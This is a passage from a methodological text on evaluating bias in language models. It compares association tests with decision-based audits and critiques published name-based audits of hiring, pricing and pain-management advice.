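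Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested this assumption with hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They strengthened or weakened the biases in embeddings, then measured both the embeddings' WEAT score and the bias of an application that used them. One application identified whom a pronoun refers to, and another detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

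No task showed a relationship that held in every condition. The clearest relationship was a moderate positive correlation in the pronoun task, but it appeared with only one of the two types of embedding. Both measures in that task used common career words, so they were unusually well matched. In English hate speech detection, one way of altering the embeddings gave a moderate positive correlation with differences in recall, the share of hate speech that the system caught. The other way gave a moderate negative correlation, so the combined data showed no relationship.

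Some of these failures may have come from comparing measures of different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests themselves. The correlations became moderate to high for the pronoun task but stayed near zero for hate speech. At a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun system's accuracy score still differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences.

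The test items can also affect how well an internal measure predicts bias in an application. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reexamined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with application bias when researchers computed both on the same dataset. When the internal measure was computed on a different dataset, the squared correlation was 0.025. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that some association measures tracked bias in a task based on occupational biographies much better than others. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a link found for one pair of measures will hold for another.

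### Short gender tests and longer writing tasks

Newer tests record what a model writes, which seems closer to real use than word positions in an embedding. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a short test of this kind predicts bias in longer texts.

Their standard test gave a model an unfinished sentence such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female next words. The test covered 20 mostly female occupations and 20 mostly male ones. For the same occupations, they also had models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have the job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and short paragraphs for English learners. They counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male.

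They calculated three metrics for every task. For occupation $o$, let $m_o$ and $f_o$ be the male and female shares, and let $s_o$ and $a_o$ be the shares that fit and contradict the stereotype. With $O$ occupations,

$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o |m_o - f_o|, \quad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o (m_o - f_o), \quad \text{stereotype} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o (s_o - a_o)$$

Two invented models show why the choice of metric matters:

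| | Nurses written as male | Mechanics written as male | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 90% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 70% | 90% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Model A follows stereotypes more closely, while model B writes about men more often.

Lum and colleagues tested nine models, but could run the standard test on only seven, because GPT-4 and Mixtral didn't provide the necessary probabilities. They ranked these seven by each metric and correlated the rankings from the standard test with those from each longer task:

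| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The correlations average 0.12, and none is significant. The longer tasks didn't predict each other well either, with average correlations from 0.04 to 0.18. A developer using the standard test to choose the least biased of three Llama 2 models would have picked correctly in three of nine comparisons, as often as by chance. Among all seven models, the standard test never identified the least biased one, but random picks would also miss all nine times about a quarter of the time if the comparisons were independent.

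With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so a useful link is still possible for skew, where two of the three correlations exceeded 0.5. Lum and colleagues conclude only that the evidence doesn't yet justify using the standard tests as proxies. They also note that nobody has validated their longer tasks as measures of real harm. A realistic test doesn't necessarily generalize, since results on their bedtime story task are a poor guide to results on their user profile task.

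### What an association test can still find

Association tests can reveal biases that other tests miss. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with GPT-4, which did well on standard benchmarks. For example, when BBQ questions lacked enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98 percent of the time.

They then gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two group labels or names after each. If the names are Julia and Ben and the words concern weddings or offices, the bias score is

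$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{wedding words given to Julia}}{\text{all words given to Julia}} + \frac{\text{office words given to Ben}}{\text{all words given to Ben}} - 1$$

The score is 1 if Julia gets only wedding words and Ben only office words, and 0 if each gets an even mix. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found associations that matched 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

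They also tested related decisions. A prompt might have the model write short profiles of Julia and Ben, then ask which of them should lead a wedding workshop and which a management workshop. Each one-unit increase in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by $e^{0.986}$, or about 2.68. If the probability of such a choice were 50 percent at a score of 0, it would be about 73 percent at a score of 1.

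This is much stronger evidence of a link than the Chilean study's, but Bai and colleagues designed the tests to match. The decisions used the same contrasts as the word lists, and GPT-4 completed both tasks in one prompt, so its word choices could have influenced its later decision. The prompts also gave no information about who was better qualified and required GPT-4 to assign the two people to different roles. When GPT-4 evaluated one person at a time, its answers were less biased, approving of women studying science 91 percent of the time and women studying humanities 100 percent of the time.

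Bai and colleagues see association tests as a first warning, since no evaluator can test every possible decision. Association tests can also give results when a model refuses to make a decision. The models refused 20 percent of the decision prompts but none of the word association prompts. An association can also be harmful without affecting a decision, for instance if a model writes stories in which only men become engineers.

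### Matching the test to the claim

Morehouse and colleagues propose a framework called EcoLevels for choosing among such tests. It sorts them by how they measure bias:

| Level | Example of a test | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Pairing names with words about status | The model links these names with lower status |
| Decision in a specific task | Scoring identical applications under different names | The model gives these names lower scores in this task |
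| Naturalistic output | Writing reference letters as a user would request them | The model writes weaker letters for people with these names |

Before choosing a test, the evaluator settles the scope and the research question and states what the results should imply. The hiring audit's claim statement is about lost interviews, so the audit needs a decision test. An association test could help explain a gap in interviews but couldn't replace measuring it.

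Morehouse and colleagues also argue that conflicting results can reveal *boundary conditions*, the circumstances in which a bias does and doesn't appear. The Chilean study and the experiments by Bai and colleagues conflict only if we expect associations to have the same effect everywhere. A plausible explanation is that a model relies on associations when a prompt gives it little other information, as in the choice of workshops, and relies on the evidence when a prompt states it explicitly. Neither study tested this directly, and they also used different models, groups and answer formats.

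### Testing the link in one audit

An evaluator can test whether associations predict decisions in the hiring audit by measuring both with the same names, model and job. For each name, the model divides 100 points between a poor and a well-off family background, and the points for "poor" are the association score. In separate sessions, as in the manipulation check, the model sees the audit's usual profiles and decides whether to interview an applicant with that name.

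The evaluator averages the answers for each name and fits

$$\text{yes rate} = \beta_0 - b \times \text{association} + \beta_1\,\text{Black} + \beta_2 \log(\text{frequency}) + \text{error}$$

where $b$ is the number of percentage points by which the yes rate falls for each extra association point. Comparing names within one model gives a larger sample than comparing models. With 80 names, a study can reliably detect a simple correlation of about 0.31, though names that share a racial group or a similar frequency make the adjusted effect harder to estimate.

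The difference in average association scores between the lists, multiplied by $b$, estimates how much of the interview gap goes with the association. The evaluator should decide before running the audit which result would count against a meaningful link. One option is to require that the 90 percent interval for this contribution lie within the claim statement's margin of 1 point. If the Black names score 20 association points higher on average, three invented results would be:

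| $b$ | Standard error of $b$ | Contribution to the gap | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.4 points | −0.09 to 0.89 | Counts against a meaningful link |
| 0.02 | 0.050 | 0.4 points | −1.25 to 2.05 | Inconclusive |
| 0.10 | 0.015 | 2.0 points | 1.51 to 2.49 | Supports a meaningful link |

(The intervals treat the 20-point difference as exact.)

The third result still wouldn't prove that the association caused the decisions, because some other property of the names could affect both. The evaluator can test the explanation further by repeating the decisions with a shorter profile without the applicant's experience. If the model relies on associations when evidence is missing, $b$ should be larger for the shorter profile.

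Evidence against the link in this audit applies only to this association, model and task. The model might still reject Black applicants more often for a reason that the association score doesn't measure, so the evaluator has to report the interview gap whatever the value of $b$.

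## Published name-based evaluations judged by these checks

Readers can apply the same checks to a published audit. They can check where the names came from, whether people and the model associate them with the intended social attribute, what the researchers did about name frequency and tokenization, and which controls and wordings they used. The answers limit what the researchers can claim.

In *What's in a Name?*, an early audit from February 2024, three Stanford researchers asked GPT-4 for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer them for a used bicycle or what salary to propose. They combined 42 prompts with 40 names and repeated each combination 100 times, which produced 168,000 answers. In another early study, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI instead assigned the name to the chatbot's user. How a chatbot treats its users is a different construct from how it judges people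 it is asked about, such as applicants or patients, so the two designs can give different results without contradicting each other.

Four audits from 2026 show more recent practice. In the phone-screen audit described earlier, Gao and colleagues also compared men with women, using 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models. In *Bias in the Tails*, four models wrote 982,656 summaries of invented résumés, which used 320 first names. Each summary had three sentences of facts and a fourth on how well the applicant fitted the job. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* collected 58,080 answers about pain and opioids from 24 configurations of 17 models. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models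 then estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short recommendation for each version.

| | *What's in a Name?* | Gao and colleagues | *Bias in the Tails* | Pain management audit | Keita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 168,000 answers from GPT-4, plus five other models | 24,024 Black–White pairs for each of 14 models | 982,656 summaries from 4 models | 58,080 answers from 24 configurations | 1,490,400 planned requests to 5 models |
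| Main result | Lower offers to sellers with Black names; mixed results on other tasks | One 2023 model favored White names; nine later ones favored Black names | Evaluations varied with the name, in no consistent direction | No difference survived correction across the whole study | Salary estimates 0.98 to 2.82% higher for male versions |
| Source of names | The best recognized names in Gaddis's survey | Two lists from résumé experiments | Voter and mortgage records | Résumé experiments, mortgage records and the researchers' own choices | Birth and census records, earlier experiments |
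| Evidence that people read them as intended | Strong | Good for the 2004 names | Population records only | None for some Hispanic and Asian names | Partial |
| Evidence that models did | None | None | None | None | Yes, for whole profiles |
| Frequency and tokenization | No matching | No matching | No very rare names; a check on name length | No matching | At least 670 full names per group |
| Controls | Three levels of detail | None | Repeated runs with the same name | Repeated runs, stated identity, detection limits | Repeated runs, separate tests of names and descriptions |
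| Wordings | 42 prompts on 14 topics | One | One for the summaries | One per set of cases | Two recruiter roles, three salary instructions |
| Claim the design supports | These names changed GPT-4's advice on some tasks | These names changed some models' answers to one prompt | Changing the name can change the evaluation | Any differences in pain ratings were small | Signals of gender changed salary estimates |
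| Strongest point | Variety of tasks | Identical profiles across many models | Separates facts from evaluation | Shows what it could have missed | Separates the name line from other wording |
| Weakest point | Class and surname vary with race | Uncertainty ignores variation between names | No swap between two names from the same group | Only two names per group in the original cases | Racial cues come with other information |

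### How the name lists limit the conclusions

The names in *What's in a Name?* have the best evidence that people recognize them. But such names also tend to suggest a lower social class, and the researchers wrote the purchase prompts to explore stereotypes about socioeconomic status. Without a second list of names matched on class, the audit can't show whether a low offer to DaQuan Washington is a response to race or to class.

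Every Black name in that audit also ends in Washington and every White name in Becker, so any response to the word "Washington" counts as a response to race. The researchers left out the name Denzel Washington because of the actor, but the surname's other associations remain.

*Bias in the Tails* also used one surname per race, so two names from the same race differed only in the first name, while names from different races differed in both parts. Pairs from different races were more likely than pairs from the same race to produce unusually large changes in the evaluative sentence. One of the study's main arguments takes this as a sign that the demographic contrast matters rather than the form of the names, but replacing more of the name could have the same effect.

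A short list of names can let one name determine the result. In its original six cases, the pain management audit used two White men's names as the reference. The model gemma3 gave patients from the other seven groups pain ratings that were 0.133 points higher on average than Greg Baker's. Compared with Todd Walsh, the difference was 0.010. With only one reference name, the researchers could have reported either figure as the effect of being a White man.

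Keita and colleagues took the opposite approach, using 670 to 1,452 different full names per group and putting no full name on more than 12 résumés. Their race cues also included affiliations and, for some groups, a language. They checked 504 versions with four models, which identified the intended group at least 98.5 percent of the time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions. The rate was 48 percent for the Native American versions and only 8 percent for the White versions, mostly because the models answered that they could not tell.

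The 8 percent means that a Black–White comparison is mainly between a profile with a clear racial signal and one without, not that the models mistook White applicants for Black ones. A comparison between White and Native American versions is much weaker, because the models often failed to identify either group. Membership of a professional society might also count as relevant experience, so no racial gap in this study can be attributed to race alone.

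### What the controls reveal

*What's in a Name?*, the pain management audit and the audit by Gao and colleagues did not match names on either token count or frequency in text. *Bias in the Tails* found that a difference in letter count between two names did not predict large changes. That is useful, but letter count is only a rough guide to token count.

The confidence intervals of Gao and colleagues allow for similarities between answers about the same job posting, but not for similarities between answers about the same name. The formula from the discussion of sample size shows how much this could matter. Suppose each list contains $k = 20$ names, and the names on a list differ in their true yes rates with a standard deviation of $s$. Ignoring all other error, a gap stops being significant when

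$$s > \frac{\text{gap}}{1.96} \times \sqrt{\frac{k}{2}}$$

The limit is about 3.4 points for GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points, but only 1.0 point for GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.61 points in favor of Black names. The paper doesn't give results for individual names, so readers can't tell whether the spread across names reaches these limits.

In the same audit, GPT-oss-120b answered yes to 13 percent of profiles in the race comparison and 45 percent in the gender comparison, although the researchers describe the same postings and prompt for both. Whatever caused this 32-point difference may have affected both members of each pair equally, which would leave the racial and gender gaps unchanged. But the difference is more than ten times the largest racial gap in the study, and the paper doesn't explain it.

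Running the same prompt repeatedly shows how much a model's answers vary when the prompt doesn't change. Keita and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's lists of five recommended jobs for the male and female versions of a résumé had an average overlap of 0.372, where 1 means identical lists, but gender may not explain the difference. In a smaller test with eight résumés, two answers to the same prompt had an overlap of 0.517, and answers for male and female versions had an overlap of 0.527. For those résumés, changing the gender cues made no detectable difference beyond the model's usual variation.

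The repeated runs in *Bias in the Tails* are harder to use as a baseline because the researchers set the temperature to zero, which often made repeated answers the same. For Gemma, 76.6 percent of repeats had identical scores for how active and decisive the applicant sounded. Swaps between two names from the same group would be a better baseline. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where a name swap produced an unusually large change, a repeat with the same name did too, so most of the large changes occurred in evaluations that were already unstable.

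### When an anchor hides a difference

*What's in a Name?* concludes that a number in the prompt can counteract bias. Without details of the bicycle, GPT-4 suggested offering an average of $154 to sellers with White names and $74 to those with Black names. When the prompt gave the bicycle's market value, the average was $394 for both groups.

In the sports prompts, the researchers told GPT-4 that similar players ranked between 40th and 50th, and it ranked the player 45th for every name. Including those numbers may have kept the names from affecting the answer. The pain management audit had the same problem in a pilot that included the patient's own pain rating, which two of the four models copied every time. The researchers removed the rating because a copied number can't show a disparity.

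A company that wants equal offers may be satisfied if GPT-4 copies a number from the prompt. But equal offers don't show that GPT-4 had stopped responding to the names, and including a number doesn't always remove the gap. When GPT-4 estimated a city council candidate's chances of winning, the average was 43 percent for both White and Black names if the prompt gave no campaign finance figures. When the prompt said the candidate had raised $300,000, the averages were 52 percent for White names and 45 percent for Black names.

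### Why the audits disagree on direction

Gao and colleagues found that most models released after 2023 favored women for interviews, while Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men. The two studies tested some of the same or closely related models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the conflict.

The salary study also changed more than the name. Male versions described the applicant with words such as "decisive", and female versions with words such as "empathetic". In a separate experiment with 300 résumés, the researchers crossed the two sets of descriptions with the two kinds of name line, which included the name, a title such as Mr. or Mrs., and pronouns. With the model in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the results were:

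| Model family | Interview gap, men minus women | Salary gap, whole male version | Salary gap, name line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.85 points | +0.62% | −0.41% (not significant) |
| DeepSeek | −2.12 points | +2.50% | +1.47% |
| Llama | −0.84 points | +3.67% | +1.33% |

(The interview gaps come from Gao and colleagues and the salary gaps from Keita and colleagues. The DeepSeek and Llama versions may differ between the studies.)

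For GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions account for the male advantage in salary. When both versions use the same description, its salary results no longer conflict with its preference for women in interviews. For DeepSeek and Llama, the male name line raised the salary even when the description stayed the same. A model might favor women when choosing whom to interview and still expect men to earn more, since men often do earn more. The titles and pronouns, the prompts or the model versions could also explain why the interview and salary results differ. To test the first explanation, a researcher could ask one model for both an interview decision and a salary, using the same names and résumés.

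*What's in a Name?* provides the clearest evidence on race that the task matters, because it compares tasks using the same names and model. GPT-4 suggested lower offers to bicycle and car sellers with Black names, but its average salary offers were higher for Black names in seven of nine hiring prompts. For a software developer with no further details, it offered an average of $75,828 to applicants with Black names and $74,488 to those with White names. The largest salary gap favored White names, with lawyers offered $2,110 more when the prompt stated their experience.

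Gao and colleagues suggest another explanation, that developers changed how they train models after 2023. Their results are consistent with this, but they tested only one model from 2023. They also found a gap of 3.01 points in favor of Black names for a small Llama model released in July 2024 and almost no gap for a larger one released that November. The two models differ in size as well as date, so the comparison can't isolate a change over time. Newer models also don't always reverse the result. *What's in a Name?* found that GPT-4o, released in 2024, still suggested offering Black sellers less for a bicycle ($150 versus $181) and for a car ($12,559 versus $14,830).

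The format can also remove a directional difference. When models scored the original résumés in *Bias in the Tails*, Black and Hispanic women tended to receive slightly higher scores and White men the lowest. When GPT-4o-mini scored only the evaluative sentence from each summary, the groups' scores no longer differed significantly. The summaries almost never included the applicant's name, so the name could affect the score only through changes it had caused in the summary.

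Some audits find hardly any difference. In the pain management audit, the six differences that remained significant after correction within a single configuration all favored Black patients, and all came from prompts that stated the patient's race. In one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave Black men pain ratings 0.147 points higher. With names instead, the difference was 0.140 points but not significant after correction, so this contrast in significance is poor evidence that the two cues work differently. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no bias linked to race or caste names in four models that screened 210 résumés. It also found that numerical scores usually distinguished changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments did, so a null result from yes-or-no answers may partly reflect a coarse measure.

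The audits differ in their names, the social class those names suggest, their prompts, their tasks and their model versions, so comparing the published averages can't separate the effects of these differences. Even Vohra and Ravikiran's five-model format audit, which reused an earlier study's names, changed the task and allowed ties.

### Rewriting an overstated conclusion

*What's in a Name?* concludes in its abstract that GPT-4's advice "systematically disadvantages" names associated with racial minorities and women, and describes the biases as "consistent across 42 prompt templates and several models". The audit's tables don't support that consistency for race. Outside hiring, many prompts show no racial gap, and GPT-4 gave chess players with Black names a slightly better chance of winning when the prompt described their skills. The researchers wrote some of the sports prompts expecting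 an advantage for Black athletes, so those results shouldn't count for or against a consistent disadvantage.

The paper's discussion is more careful. It distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which is treating someone differently because of race, from *disparate impact*, which is when a practice affects racial groups differently without a sound justification. The researchers acknowledge that a name-based design doesn't directly identify the effect of race, and they prefer to interpret their results as evidence of adverse effects that could contribute to a disparate impact case.

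A conclusion about race that stays within the design could read:

We compared GPT-4's advice about people with 20 first names that Americans usually read as Black, each with the surname Washington, and 20 usually read as White, each with the surname Becker. When we gave no details of the item for sale, GPT-4 suggested offering sellers with Black names $80 less for a bicycle and about $2,300 less for a car. When we described the item, the gaps were $4 and $24. The direction of the gap varied between tasks, and average salary offers were higher for Black names in seven of nine hiring prompts. The names also suggest different social classes, and we did not test which differences GPT-4 responded to. The results therefore show that the names affected particular kinds of advice, not that race has a general effect.

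The rewrite keeps the finding that matters most to a seller, since an $80 difference is more than half of the $154 offer. It removes the claim of consistency and states the unresolved confound. A reader could still reasonably worry that the same model would treat real Black sellers badly, but would know that the audit didn't test this prediction.

### The minimum publication record

Most of the doubts about these audits concern facts that the researchers could have published at little cost. For others to judge an audit's validity, its record should include at least:

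- the claim statement, including the harm, the reference point and the margin, with the date on which the researchers fixed it
- every full name, its source, the rule for selecting it and any ratings of the race, class, age and gender it suggests
- the model's inferences about each name in the audit prompt, with separate counts of "unknown" answers and refusals
- each name's token count in the tested model and an estimate of its frequency in text
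- the complete prompts, including the system instructions, paraphrases and controls
- the exact model version, provider, settings and dates of the requests
- every raw answer, labeled by name, prompt and run, including invalid answers
- the control results, and the gap with a standard error that allows for variation between names
- the detection limit, the number of comparisons and any changes to the analysis after the researchers saw results

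The pain management audit comes closest to this standard. Its public repository contains the cases, names, code and saved responses, and the researchers kept each model on one provider where they could. The paid requests whose answers they analyzed cost $14.68, so even a study with a small budget can keep good records.

They also disclosed a problem with their analysis. Between two interim runs, one corrected p-value fell from 0.064 to 0.044 although the data behind it had not changed. Their program had drawn random numbers for all the comparisons from a single sequence, so adding a model altered the results for the others. They gave each comparison its own sequence and increased the number of random draws. Without the disclosure, readers could not have known that a result could cross the significance threshold for this reason.

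Details of separate runs are just as important. For one of the two recruiter roles, Keita and colleagues got 12,231 of Mistral's 28,673 usable salary answers from a later run on local hardware. They warn against attributing differences between the roles to the role alone, because the software and settings sometimes changed too.

If a paper has room for only one more table, that table should list each name with its number of answers and average result. Another researcher could then recalculate the uncertainty with names as the sample, leave out one name at a time, or add token counts and class ratings that the original researchers did not collect.
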